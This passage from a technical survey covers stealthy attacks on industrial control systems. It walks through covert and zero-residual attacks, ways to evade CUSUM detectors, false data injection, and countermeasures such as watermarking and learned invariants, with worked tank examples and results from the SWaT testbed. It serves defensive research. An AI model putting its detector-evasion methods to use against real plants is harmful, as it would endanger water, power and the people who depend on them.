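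Suppose an attacker can change only the reading from the water tank's single level sensor. The volume carries over from one step to the next, so $A = 1$ and the only solution is $s = 1$, a constant offset. Readings that are always 100 millimetres too high match the correct readings from a tank that started 100 millimetres fuller. A frozen reading can be detected while the valve is open, because the known flows should be raising the water whatever its starting level. If the tank also lost a tenth of its water every six minutes through an open outlet, $s$ would be 0.9, and the attacker would have to shrink the offset by a tenth every six minutes to keep it hidden. In an unstable plant $s$ can exceed one, which is the case Mo and Sinopoli found in 2010.

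If operators know the true level when the attack begins, they can see a sudden offset of 100 millimetres as a jump. Sensor noise makes the attack harder to detect because the attacker can introduce the offset gradually. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that any attack that is undetectable in a noise-free plant remains undetectable when there is noise, and that noise can hide additional falsifications.

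They also showed that a check can detect much more if it follows the plant over time. The power grid's bad data test checks each moment's readings separately. It misses false data injection, and it also misses every disturbance of the plant itself, because a disturbed plant's true readings always fit its present state. To evade a check over time, an attack must also be consistent with the plant's equations of motion, which is much harder.

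An attack can go undetected even when no reading is falsified, as a simulation of a small power system with three generators and six buses shows. The monitor reads the rotor angle and speed of the first generator. An attacker who can vary the load at two buses chooses the variations so that they affect only the other two generators. In the simulation, those two became unstable while the first ran normally.

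Engineers can find this weakness from the layout of the system alone. They draw an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences, then count how many paths run from the attacked points to the sensors without sharing a variable. Two attacked points need two such paths, but here every path runs through the same variables near the first generator. Replacing the speed measurement with the voltage angle at the sixth bus opens a second path. Some undetectable attacks remain if the starting state is unknown, but all the values of $s$ that Pasqualetti and colleagues calculated for these attacks correspond to deviations that die away.

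Their other example is a water network with 96 junctions and seven pressure sensors. An attacker steals water from a reservoir, adjusts a pump to make up for the lost pressure, and falsifies the one sensor at the reservoir. The other six sensors are accurate and show nothing unusual. The attacker needs to know only the part of the model that links the reservoir to the pump.

### How many false sensors an estimator can correct

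Detecting an attack is easier than recovering the true state despite it. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, asked how many sensors an attacker can corrupt before the true state can no longer be recovered. They let the false readings be any size and assumed only that at most $q$ of the $p$ sensors are corrupt, without specifying which.

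Recovery is possible if the remaining sensors would still determine the state after the removal of any $2q$ sensors. Formally, for every difference $z \neq 0$ between two possible starting states,

$$\left|\operatorname{supp}(Cz) \cup \operatorname{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \operatorname{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\right| > 2q,$$

where $\operatorname{supp}$ lists the sensors at which a vector is not zero. The left side counts the sensors whose readings would ever differ between the two starting states over $T$ steps. This condition is known as sparse observability.

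The factor of two arises because an attacker can make a false state fit the data as well as the true one. Suppose only $2q$ sensors distinguish the two states, and the attacker corrupts $q$ of them to match the false state. Each state is then consistent with the data if exactly $q$ sensors are wrong.

With three sensors on the same tank, an engineer can work out the true level even if one reading is false. If the true level is 600 millimetres and an attacker changes one sensor to 700, either the level is 600 and one sensor is wrong, or it is 700 and two are wrong. An engineer who is sure that at most one is wrong can conclude that the level is 600. If the attacker changes two sensors to 700, the same reasoning gives 700. This happened on the pipe with three flow meters in the previous section, where the engineer discarded the accurate meter because the two false ones agreed, and no other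 method could have done better from the same readings.

With five sensors, the estimator can correct two false readings. If the sensors read 600, 600, 600, 700 and 700, and at most two are false, then the false ones must be the two that read 700. Adding a fourth sensor to three does not raise the limit above one, because two false readings could tie with two true ones. In general, the estimator can correct up to $\lceil p/2 - 1\rceil$ of $p$ sensors, which is the largest whole number below half of $p$. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) reached the same limit for an attacker who switches between sensors over time.

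Detecting an attack requires fewer unaltered sensors than identifying which readings are false. If the attacker changes two of the three tank sensors, they still disagree with the third, so an alarm goes off even though the engineer cannot tell which readings to trust. The attacker can avoid an alarm only by changing all three together. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved more generally that an attacker can keep some set of $k$ attack points from being identified if and only if an undetectable attack on at most $2k$ points exists.

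The sensors do not have to measure the same thing, because the plant's equations relate a tank's current level to an earlier flow. Fawzi and colleagues showed that almost all combinations of $A$ and $C$, in the mathematical sense, reach the limit of $\lceil p/2 - 1\rceil$ corrupted sensors. Real plants are often among the exceptions because many of their variables do not affect one another. For example, two unconnected tanks with three sensors each have six sensors, so the formula gives a limit of two. But an attacker who corrupts two sensors on the same tank can prevent that tank's true state from being recovered, so the actual limit is one.

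Finding the state also takes a lot of computation. The best method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data, and with twenty sensors, of which up to nine may be false, there are more than 400,000 sets to consider. Fawzi and colleagues proposed minimising the total size of the discrepancies instead, which a computer can do quickly. For several equal sensors on one tank, this gives the median reading. In a larger plant, the quick method may correct fewer false sensors than the best method, because it can correct $q$ of them only if every group of $q$ sensors responds less strongly to any change of state than all the other sensors together.

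If any controller can stabilise the plant despite false sensor readings, then an estimator can also recover the plant's state despite them. An engineer can therefore design the estimator and the controller separately, placing a resilient estimator in front of an ordinary controller that acts on the estimated state.

### The covert attack

Smith (2011), in *A decoupled feedback structure for covertly appropriating networked control systems*, described an attacker who takes over a plant while the original controller continues to receive normal readings. The attacker adds a signal $\nu$ to the controller's command $u_c$, uses a model to predict what $\nu$ will do to the plant, and subtracts the prediction from the readings. If $P$ stands for the plant's response to commands, $\hat{P}$ for the attacker's model of it and $d$ for disturbances and noise, the controller receives

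$$y = P(u_c + \nu) + d - \hat{P}\nu = Pu_c + d + (P - \hat{P})\nu.$$

If the model is exact, the last term is zero and the controller receives the same readings it would have received without an attack, including the true noise and the response to every real disturbance. This makes the covert attack harder to detect than a replay, in which the readings come from another day.

The equation holds for any controller, including one that is nonlinear or changes over time, and Smith's attacker does not need to know how the controller works. Replacing a hand-written rule with a learned one therefore offers no protection against this attack. The attacker needs access to both the commands and the readings, and the plant must be close to linear.

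Smith simulated the attack on two irrigation canals with sluice gates. The attacker aimed to keep the first canal 0.1 metres below the operators' target. When the attack began, the true level fell from 0.64 to 0.54 metres while the controller continued to receive a reading of 0.64. When the operators later raised the target to 0.94 metres, the true level rose only to 0.84. The largest visible sign of the attack was a 0.03-metre deviation in the second canal's reading, which lasted ten minutes. The simulation left out sensor noise, and Smith judged that ordinary noise and small disturbances would have hidden the deviation.

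The term $(P - \hat{P})\nu$ shows why concealment depends on the accuracy of the attacker's model. Suppose the attacker lets an extra cubic metre per hour into the tank but overestimates the effect of the valve by 10 percent. The reported volume then rises 0.1 cubic metres per hour too slowly, well within the threshold of 0.35. With the same 10 percent error, the attacker could hide an extra inflow of up to 3.5 cubic metres per hour, but if the error were 40 percent, even one extra cubic metre per hour would set off the alarm. Smith thought it was enough for the error to stay within the margin that the controller was designed to tolerate, and left a more precise limit for later work. A detector with a tight threshold could require a more accurate model than this margin implies.

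*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes covert attacks as provably undetectable if the attacker knows the plant, controller and detector completely. It calls this assumption a useful worst case that may not reflect every practical situation. According to *Intelligent Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2025), Smith's original proposal included no way for the attacker to learn the model, and later researchers added one by fitting models to intercepted signals. *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (Mattos, Bhaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which an attacker used this approach to learn enough about a noise-free motor to control it without triggering an alarm.

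### Teaching the attacker a false model

If the attack depends on a good model, defenders can try to poison the data from which the attacker learns it. Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues proposed this in *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (November 2026). Their method adds small errors to the signals of a decoy, a simulated control system that a defender sets up for intruders to find.

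Their attacker listens to a motor's commands and speed readings and trains a neural network to predict the speed. The defender does not have this network, so the defender first trains 30 networks of the same kind from different random starting points. For each recorded reading, the defender calculates which small change would most increase the networks' prediction error and averages the answers. If $\mathcal{G}_j$ is the average for reading $j$, the defender adds

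$$\Delta_j = \epsilon\,\frac{\mathcal{G}_j}{\max_i |\mathcal{G}_i|},$$

so that the largest change equals a chosen limit $\epsilon$. The defender changes only the two seconds after the motor switches on or off, when the signals carry the most information about how it behaves.

In simulation, attackers who trained models on these signals had larger prediction errors than attackers whose data contained random noise of the same overall strength. This difference grew with the size of the changes. Altering only the most influential quarter of the readings in each two-second window worked almost as well as altering all of them. The changes also degraded models that the attacker fitted by a standard method without a neural network.

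Fernandes and colleagues intend the method only for decoys, because false signals in a working plant could disturb the process. An attacker who listens to the real plant therefore still collects accurate data. The false signals must also look physically plausible to someone with a rough idea of how the motor behaves, which conflicts with the need for large changes. The motor's target speed was at most 1 radian per second, and the tests used limits of up to 0.2. The tests measured success by the error of the attacker's model, but whether an error of a given size would expose a covert attack also depends on how strongly the attacker manipulates the plant and how tight the detector's threshold is.

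### Choosing which measurements to protect

The conditions for undetectable attacks also tell defenders where protection is worth its cost. For the bad data test on a power grid, a meter's security index is the smallest number of meters that an attacker has to change together to falsify that meter without affecting the residual:

$$\alpha_j = \min_c \|Hc\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad (Hc)_j \neq 0.$$

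Here $\|Hc\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries of $Hc$, and $(Hc)_j$ is the false amount added to meter $j$. On the pipe with three flow meters, every meter has an index of three. In the grids from the previous section, the easiest attacks changed four meters around a bus with a single line. If the operators protect one of the two flow meters on that line, the attacker can no longer change the angle at that bus alone and must shift the angle at the neighbouring bus by the same amount. That affects all of the neighbouring bus's other lines and requires many more false readings.

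Operators must protect at least thirteen meters on the 14-bus grid, one for each unknown angle, to rule out every false data injection. A check over time needs far fewer. Pasqualetti and colleagues modelled the same grid with the motion of its generators and assumed that an attacker could falsify every measurement except one rotor angle. Every attack on the readings was then detectable. The rotor's movement over time reflects the rest of the grid, so the whole state can in principle be reconstructed from that one angle, and any other reading that disagrees with the reconstruction must be false.

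Protecting the single angle instead of thirteen meters is enough only under strong assumptions. The model is linear, the reconstruction ignores noise, and every change in generation and demand is treated as known, whereas customers in a real grid switch equipment on and off without notice. The result also covers only false readings, so an attacker who can disturb the grid itself may still find a hidden attack.

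A protected measurement also exposes a covert attack if it responds to the altered command. The attacker cannot subtract the effect of $\nu$ from that reading, so the full effect appears in the residual. In the tank, a second level sensor on its own cable would show the extra cubic metre per hour. In the stolen water example, a flow meter between the reservoir and the pump would register the theft unless the attacker falsified its reading too. A sensor elsewhere in the network would not detect the theft.

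Fawzi and colleagues found a further use for protection that suits plants where a learned controller sits above ordinary control loops. They considered a local loop wired securely to its sensors and a supervisory system above it that receives the same readings over a vulnerable network. If a single command can steer the plant's whole state, an engineer can tune the local loop so that the supervisory system can correct the maximum number of false sensors. The engineer can still choose almost freely how quickly the plant responds.

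### Physical watermarking

Protecting a sensor is expensive, so Mo and Sinopoli proposed in 2009 that the controller should test the readings itself by adding a small random watermark to each command,

$$u_k = u_k^* + \Delta u_k,$$

where $u_k^*$ is the command it would normally give and $\Delta u_k$ is drawn afresh each time from a normal distribution with zero mean and covariance $\Omega$. The plant's response to these changes must reappear in the readings. *Physical authentication of control systems* developed the method further, with Stuxnet as its example of the threat. *Physical authentication of control systems* (2015) is also the source of a stronger test described below.

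The simplest detector is the chi-square test on the Kalman filter's prediction errors. Without an attack, the watermark does not disturb it, because the filter takes the random changes into account and the sum $g_k$ still averages $mT$ for $m$ sensors and a window of $T$ readings. During a replay, the filter predicts the effect of today's watermark while the recording contains the effect of an old one. Liu, Mo and Johansson give the resulting average as

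$$mT + 2T\operatorname{tr}(C^{\top}S^{-1}C\Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = \mathcal{A}\Lambda\mathcal{A}^{\top} + B\Omega B^{\top},$$

where $\mathcal{A} = (A+BK)(I-GC)$ is the product that decided whether a replay stayed hidden in the previous section, and $\Lambda$ measures how far the watermark's effects build up in the predictions.

The price is poorer control. An engineer typically chooses the controller to minimise a cost $J$, the long-run average of $x^{\top}Mx + u^{\top}Vu$, which penalises deviations of the plant and large commands. The watermark raises this cost by

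$$\Delta J = \operatorname{tr}\left[(V + B^{\top}RB)\,\Omega\right],$$

where the matrix $R$ expresses how much a deviation now will cost later.

We can compare the two effects using the tank, assuming that its pump speed is adjustable and its prediction errors still have a spread of 0.02 cubic metres. In this example, the filter gain is 0.25, the product $\mathcal{A}$ is 0.6, the window covers ten readings, and the alarm threshold is 18.3.

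| Spread of the watermark (m³ per six minutes) | Average of the test sum during a replay | Spread of the tank's true volume in normal running (m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 17.8 | 0.021 |
| 0.02 | 41.3 | 0.035 |

The larger watermark makes a replay obvious but almost triples the normal variation in the tank's volume. With the smaller one, a replay triggers an alarm in somewhat less than half of the windows, compared with 5 percent during normal operation, so the operators would probably still notice it within a few windows.

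A better test makes use of the fact that the defender has a record of the watermark. From it, the detector can calculate the average error $\mu_k$ that a replay would produce at each step, and then compare how well the actual error $r_k$ fits normal running and how well it fits a replay:

$$r_k^{\top}S^{-1}r_k - (r_k-\mu_k)^{\top}(S + C\Lambda C^{\top})^{-1}(r_k-\mu_k) \geq \eta.$$

The alarm goes off when the left side reaches the threshold $\eta$. Suppose the larger watermark has recently raised the predicted volume by 0.04 cubic metres, so that $\mu_k = -0.04$. The left side is then 4 if the reading falls short of the prediction by that amount, and about −1.6 if the reading matches the prediction. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test of the same error detects more replays at the same false-alarm rate.

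Engineers can also choose the watermark that gives the most detection for a given loss of control performance. Both quantities grow in proportion to $\Omega$, so a computer can find an optimal watermark efficiently. Such a watermark varies the actuators together in one fixed combination. Liu, Mo and Johansson describe watermarks that the controller applies only periodically to reduce the loss of performance, and a method that learns the plant's parameters while it generates the watermark.

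All of these methods can detect readings that an attacker has replaced, but not true readings that an attacker has added something to, because those still contain the response to the watermark. They therefore miss false data injection and covert attacks that use an accurate model. Smith noted that probing signals would not reveal the attacker he described. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved more generally that no test signal can make an undetectable attack on a linear plant detectable, because the response to the signal is just added to the rest of the output. An attacker who can read the commands and knows the plant could even replay old readings and add the correct response to the current watermark.

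Multiplicative watermarking changes the sensor readings instead of the commands. A filter at each sensor scrambles the reading before it enters the network, and a matching filter at the controller restores it, without reducing control performance when there is no attack. If an attacker on the network subtracts a predicted effect from the scrambled signal, the subtraction no longer cancels the true effect unless the attacker also knows the filter. Liu, Mo and Johansson report versions that detect replay and hidden false data injection. The sensor must be able to run the filter and keep the filter's settings secret, and the method does not help if the attacker alters the reading before it reaches the filter.

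In *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) proposed a related change, in which the plant and the control station exchange combinations of residuals over the network instead of raw readings and commands. They observed that the structure of standard detectors makes them miss replay, zero-dynamics and covert attacks. Exchanging residuals also keeps the raw signals from an eavesdropper who wants to learn the plant's model.

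## How much harm a hidden attack can do, 2016 to 2019

By 2015, control theorists had shown that some attacks on a plant are invisible to every possible check. Attackers rarely need such an attack, because they can stay below the threshold of a real detector. In 2016, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues accepted in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* that a well-informed attacker will always be able to do this, and asked how much damage the attacker can do while undetected. An engineer can use the answer to choose between two detectors even if the same attacker can evade both.

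### The tank below its threshold

In the first section's example, an attacker made the water tank's reported volume rise by 0.4 cubic metres per hour instead of the true 0.7, which left a residual of 0.3, below the threshold of 0.35. If the tank has a floor area of 1.5 square metres, the unreported 0.3 cubic metres raise the water by 0.3/1.5 = 0.2 metres every hour.

The attacker can keep widening the gap while the tank empties by making the reading fall slightly too fast. After 90 minutes the gap is 300 millimetres, as wide as the safe band between the alarm limits of 500 and 800. The operator's display could then show 500 millimetres while the water was at 800, and the controller would keep filling the tank. The residual is still 0.3, as it was in the first minute, so the check is no closer to raising an alarm. An attacker who kept the residual right at the threshold would need only 77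 minutes to open the same gap.

### Damage against false alarms

Many researchers had judged detectors by their detection rate, the share of attacks that set off an alarm. Urbina and colleagues found that this rate depends mostly on who picks the attacks. When they launched crude or random attacks on the SWaT testbed, one of their tests detected 100 percent of them. Against attacks built to stay below that test's threshold, the rate would be zero. In a longer version of the study, they add that some earlier papers had used random signals, which resemble ordinary equipment faults, as their attacks.

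Their replacement plots two quantities against each other for each threshold $\tau$. One is the largest deviation per unit of time that an attacker can cause without an alarm. In slightly simplified notation, with $y_i$ the true readings and $y^a_i$ the false ones, it is

$$D(\tau) = \max_{y^a} \frac{\max_i |y_i - y^a_i|}{T_{\text{attack}}} \quad \text{such that no alarm sounds.}$$

The other is the expected time between false alarms, which the engineer estimates by running the detector on attack-free data of duration $T_E$ and counting the alarms:

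$$E[T_{fa}] \approx \frac{T_E}{n_{FA}}.$$

If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one allows less damage. Both measures are necessary because a detector could avoid every false alarm by never raising an alarm, or catch every attack by always raising one.

Measuring false alarms in hours also makes them easier to judge than a percentage does. A false alarm rate of just 0.1 percent would mean 86 false alarms a day for a detector that makes a decision every second, but one or two for a detector that decides every minute.

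The attacker in this metric knows the plant model, the test and the threshold, and designs a new attack whenever the defender changes the threshold. Lowering the threshold still helps, because the attacker then has to follow the plant's expected behaviour more closely. Urbina and colleagues estimated the worst case with a greedy attack, which at every step sends a false reading as far from the prediction as possible without causing an alarm. They tried several other strategies on recorded data and none did more damage. But they say the best strategy depends on the process, so the greedy attack may not be the worst one everywhere.

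### Adding up small residuals

The check on the tank looks at one residual at a time. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - b), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

At each step, the CUSUM detector adds the size of the residual to a running total $S$ and subtracts a fixed allowance $b$, but never lets $S$ fall below zero. When $S$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$, the detector raises an alarm and resets $S$ to zero. The chi-square test adds up residuals only over a fixed window, whereas a small excess over $b$ stays in the CUSUM total until residuals smaller than $b$ cancel it.

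The engineer sets $b$ somewhat above the average size of the residual during normal operation, so that the total usually stays near zero. If $b$ is too low, ordinary noise pushes the total up until it causes a false alarm. A higher $\tau$ makes false alarms rarer but delays true ones.

Suppose the tank's detector checks once per minute, the normal residual averages 0.05 cubic metres per hour, and the engineer chooses $b = 0.1$ and $\tau = 2$. The attack with a residual of 0.3 now adds 0.2 to the total every minute. The alarm sounds after eleven minutes, when the reading is wrong by 37 millimetres.

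An attacker who knows both settings can do more harm. The greedy attack first raises the total as far as $\tau$ allows without an alarm, then keeps it there by holding the residual at exactly $b$. In the tank, the first step causes an error of 22 millimetres, and each hour of the second adds 67 millimetres. The table shows how the settings affect this attack.

| Check | Error gained at the start | Error gained per hour afterwards | Time to reach 300 mm |
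|---|---|---|---|
| Single residual, threshold 0.35 | none | 233 mm | 1 h 17 min |
| CUSUM, $b = 0.1$, $\tau = 4$ | 44 mm | 67 mm | 3 h 50 min |
| CUSUM, $b = 0.1$, $\tau = 2$ | 22 mm | 67 mm | 4 h 10 min |
| CUSUM, $b = 0.06$, $\tau = 2$ | 22 mm | 40 mm | 6 h 57 min |

Doubling $\tau$ shortens the defender's time by only twenty minutes, while lowering $b$ adds almost three hours. Since $b$ has to stay above the normal residual, slowing the attacker further requires a better model or better sensors. CUSUM never stops this attack, but it gives the staff more time to compare the reading with something the attacker does not control.

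### Trials on a water plant, a utility's network and a simulated grid

Urbina and colleagues ran a real version of the tank attack on SWaT, launching 20 hidden attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. The PLC filled the tank from 0.5 to 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres, so an attacker needed an error of 0.3 metres by the time the false reading reached 0.8. With the single-residual test, the attacker could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. With CUSUM, a threshold that gave about 170 minutes between false alarms prevented a spill.

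They considered that number of false alarms tolerable. It amounts to eight or nine a day from one tank. The estimate is rough because the eight hours of attack-free data would contain only about three alarms at that rate.

In another stage of SWaT, the choice of model mattered as much as the choice of test. A pump there adds acid to the water when the pH sensor reads above 7.05 and stops when it reads below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 damages the filter membranes and pipes. In one attack, the pump ignored commands to stop and reported that it was off. CUSUM detected this and the single-residual test did not, although the researchers had set both to a false alarm probability of 1 percent. But a greedy attack could still bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes when CUSUM used a linear model, and in more than five minutes when it used the most detailed nonlinear model. None of the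 models could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely.

A large water utility in the United States let the team record traffic on its control network, which had more than 100 PLCs. Only 3.2 percent of the signals varied continuously, and 91.5 percent never changed. The researchers could not attack a working utility, so they inserted ten-minute attacks into the recording. At the same rate of false alarms, CUSUM again limited the attacker more than the single-residual test did. Predicting a signal from its own past and from a closely correlated signal reduced the possible damage further, provided the attacker had falsified only one of the two signals.

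The last trial simulated a power grid that should run at 60 hertz, with an attacker who controlled the actuators but not the sensors. Models that used the commands as well as past readings kept the frequency error about ten times smaller than models that used past readings alone. This was also the only trial in which the single-residual test ever allowed less damage than CUSUM. That happened when the thresholds were so low that a false alarm occurred every two or three seconds, because with a single-residual threshold below $b$, the attacker gains less at each step than CUSUM would allow. No operator could work with so many alarms, so the exception has little practical value.

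The damage also depended on the control rule. When the attacker manipulated actuators, a controller that responded only to the present error left the frequency far from 60 hertz for as long as the attack lasted. A controller that also responded to the sum of past errors, as PID control does, brought the frequency back, and the attacker could stay hidden only by reducing the manipulation to zero. The temporary error could still be large, and a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators. When the attacker falsified sensors instead, responding to past errors made no difference to the long-term harm. A plant that replaces a controller that uses past errors with a learned one could lose its protection against actuator attacks, unless the learned controller also corrects persistent errors.

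All these results depend on where the detector gets its data. On SWaT, the monitor read messages between the PLC and the field devices, but at the utility it had to rely on what the PLCs reported. Urbina and colleagues worked out that if any two of the PLC, sensors and actuators are trustworthy, a monitor can detect an attack on the third. If only the sensors are trustworthy, it can detect attacks other than the zero-dynamics ones from the previous section. If only the PLC or only the actuators are trustworthy, an attack may remain completely hidden.

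### Rules that must always hold

Other researchers at SWaT used physical invariants, conditions that readings and actuator states must satisfy whenever the plant works normally. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) distinguishes state-dependent invariants, which apply only when a valve or pump is in a certain state, from state-agnostic ones, which always apply. A state-dependent invariant might require the flow meter behind an open valve to register a flow. The state-agnostic invariants for SWaT are mass balances, one for each tank, with thresholds the researchers set by experiment.

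*Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System* describes an experiment in which researchers coded a single invariant into a SWaT controller and launched three types of stealthy attack in different states of the plant. Although the set-up was simple, the results pointed to difficulties in using invariants in operating plants. One likely difficulty is that readings can briefly break an invariant while equipment changes state. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, which still uses mass balances and valve rules on SWaT data in 2026, notes this problem with such rules.

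An attacker who controls several devices can make them agree with one another. Adepu and Mathur (2016), in *Distributed Detection of Single-Stage Multipoint Cyber Attacks in a Water Treatment Plant*, proposed a distributed method for detecting attacks on two or more sensors or actuators in the same stage. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues used the connection between two stages of a water treatment process so that a CUSUM detector could find an attack downstream of the attacker's change. To evade this check, the attacker has to falsify the neighbouring stage as well.

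Engineers normally write invariants by hand from the plant's design, which is slow and misses relations between distant parts. In *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019) extracted them from recorded data. Their program turned each record into a set of simple statements, such as "this pump is off" or "this level is below 59.04", and searched for rules of the form "whenever $X$ holds, $Y$ holds". It kept a rule only if the rule had no exceptions in the training log and applied often enough to be unlikely to hold by chance.

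SWaT's public data set covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 types of attack. Feng and colleagues learned their rules from the first five days, tuned them on the next two, and compared them with the 38 rules from SWaT's design. They also tested a neural network that predicts the next readings and raises an alarm when a single residual is too large.

| Check | Normal records wrongly flagged | Attack records flagged | Attack types detected, of 36 |
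|---|---|---|---|
| 38 design rules | 0.51% | 75.9% | 18 |
| Neural network residual | 0.57% | 62.1% | 11 |
| 5,805 learned rules | 0.03% | 70.9% | 19 |
| 17,737 learned rules | 0.12% | 78.8% | 33 |

The larger set of learned rules did best, although the last column uses a low threshold. An attack type counts as detected there if the check flagged its records more often than normal ones. With a threshold five times higher, the counts fall to 31 for the larger learned set, 15 for the design rules and 9 for the neural network.

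Feng and colleagues attribute part of the invariants' advantage to slow attacks. A falsified level may never produce a large residual, but as the error accumulates, it is likely to contradict a pump, valve or other reading that a rule links to it. This makes invariants a useful addition to the tank's mass balance, which a slow drift satisfies at every step. However, the comparison provides little evidence of how invariants would perform against CUSUM, because the neural network's test did not accumulate residuals.

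Learned rules raise false alarms during normal but unfamiliar events unless the log they are learned from covers the plant's full range of operation. Many of them also reflect the existing PLC program more than the laws of physics. An example is a rule that a certain pump runs whenever one tank is full and another is low. A learned controller that finds a better time to run the pump will break this rule without any attack. The method also assumes a clean log. It keeps a rule only if the log contains no exceptions to it, so one false record in the right place is enough to remove a valid rule.

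Later work drew rules from other sources. *Learning from Mutants* (2018) planted faults in SWaT's control programs and trained a classifier on the resulting data to separate normal from abnormal behaviour. *INVARLLM* (2024) uses language models to help extract invariants and tests them statistically against the data. One candidate rule described a sound physical relation but left out flows from other connected pipes, and it scored 0.348, below the cut-off of 0.386. When the researchers added those flows, the score rose to 0.712.

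### Attacks that keep the running total at zero

The greedy attack on CUSUM requires the attacker to know $\tau$ and to keep track of the detector's running total. Ghaeini, Tippenhauer and Zhou (2019), in *Zero Residual Attacks on Industrial Control Systems and Stateful Countermeasures*, argued that this is hard in practice, because any noise the attacker cannot predict makes the attacker's copy of the total drift away from the real one. They designed an attack that avoids the problem. If $\hat{y}^a_{k+1}$ is the detector's prediction from the false readings, the attacker sends

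$$y^a_{k+1} = \hat{y}^a_{k+1} \pm b.$$

The residual is then $b$, so the detector adds $b$ and subtracts $b$, and the total stays at zero whatever the threshold is. (The name "zero-residual attack" is slightly misleading, because only the total is zero.) In the tank, the error in the reading still grows by 67 millimetres per hour. The attacker gives up only the 22 millimetres of error that the greedy attack adds at the start, so keeping $\tau$ secret protects the defender very little.

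A residual that never varies would look suspicious to anyone who plotted it. In a second version, the attacker therefore measures the plant's real residual at each step and moves the false reading away from the prediction by a fraction $\beta$ of its size, always in the direction that serves the attack. The false residuals vary like real noise but are smaller, so they usually stay below $b$ even if the attacker doesn't know $b$ exactly. The attacker runs two estimators, one on the true readings to follow the plant and one on the false readings to reproduce the detector's predictions.

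This concealment slows the attack. Ghaeini and colleagues used $\beta = 0.7$ on SWaT. With that value and a normal residual of 0.05 cubic metres per hour, the error in the example tank grows by only 23 millimetres per hour and takes almost 13 hours to reach 300 millimetres. A daily manual check of the tank might therefore stop the attack, even though CUSUM would not.

To catch it automatically, Ghaeini and colleagues trained a classifier on records labelled as normal or attack. Its inputs included the current command, reading, prediction and residual, along with sums over the last two minutes of the commands, the residuals, and the changes in the readings and predictions. They took the data from three days of SWaT operation and compared nine learning methods. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It flagged 99.6 percent of the attack records, and 99.4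 percent of the records it flagged came from attacks. A support vector machine, another common type of classifier, flagged only 15 percent of the attack records in the same data. When the researchers simulated heavy extra noise, the share of attack records that the random forest missed rose from 0.4 to 4.5 percent.

These figures show that the attack left a recognisable pattern in SWaT's data, but they are weaker evidence that the classifier would catch the next attacker. The researchers split the records at random into training and test sets, ten times over, so the classifier was tested on records very similar to those it had trained on, which could come from seconds apart in the same attack. They also went back to reporting detection rates, and they used attacks designed to evade CUSUM rather than the new classifier. The metric of Urbina and colleagues would instead capture how much damage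 an attacker could do after adapting to the classifier, which precision and sensitivity do not measure.

### From a testbed to a full-size plant

SWaT has real pumps, valves and chemistry, but it produces only five gallons of drinking water a minute, according to *Towards Learning and Verifying Invariants of Cyber-Physical Systems by Code Mutation* (2016). Experiments on SWaT can show that an attack works on real equipment and that one test limits the damage more than another, but the error in millimetres and the time until a spill do not carry over directly to larger plants. For example, if a reservoir had a thousand times the inflow of the example tank and ten thousand times the floor area, and the test's threshold were the same percentage of inflow, the error in its water level would grow a tenth as fast.

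False alarm rates are harder to extrapolate from a testbed to a utility. Eleven days of testbed data include no change of season and little of the maintenance and ageing that a utility undergoes, all of which can produce large residuals without an attack. False alarms also increase with the number of checks. If a plant ran 100 independent checks and each raised a false alarm every 170 minutes, its operators would receive one every 1.7 minutes. Urbina and colleagues therefore consider data from operating plants the best basis for estimating false alarms, even though researchers cannot launch attacks there.

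Testbeds also limit the attacks that researchers can try. Hiding an attack on SWaT's pumps would have meant switching them on and off fast enough to break them, so the team studied actuator attacks in simulation. Simulations don't have this limit, but their physics may be wrong. The SWaT simulator is less accurate on the physical side because nobody knows the exact equations that govern the plant.

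None of the trials settled what a plant should do after an alarm, which Urbina and colleagues named as one of the biggest challenges for future work. Cárdenas, a member of that team, had earlier worked with other colleagues on a controller that responds to an alarm by replacing its sensor readings with the predicted effects of its own commands. The earlier group judged a false alarm by whether this response could make the plant unsafe.

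## Backup controllers, from the 1990s to learned controllers in working plants

One possible response to an alarm is to hand the plant to a backup controller. Engineers developed this method in the 1990s, mainly to install new control software on running plants without causing a shutdown. It also suits learned controllers, whose rules nobody can fully check in advance. To keep the plant safe, the backup must take over early enough, which requires a physical model and accurate information about the plant's state.

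### Upgrading the software of a running plant

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose research department had found a way to improve its product. The improvement required only a small change to the PLC programs, but the technician who wrote them had left. The last attempt to modify them had stopped the whole process, so the line manager did not want the improvement.

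The usual protection against computer failures was to run the same program on several computers and use the majority's output. But identical copies contain identical design errors, and voting hinders upgrades. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the rest outvote the new program no matter how good it is. A single bug in the new program can bring down the system if they upgrade the majority.

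Asking separate teams to write different versions avoids identical errors but divides the budget. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on a 2001 paper by Sha, gives a simple model of the cost. The probability that a program runs for a time $t$ without failing is

$$R = e^{-kCt/E},$$

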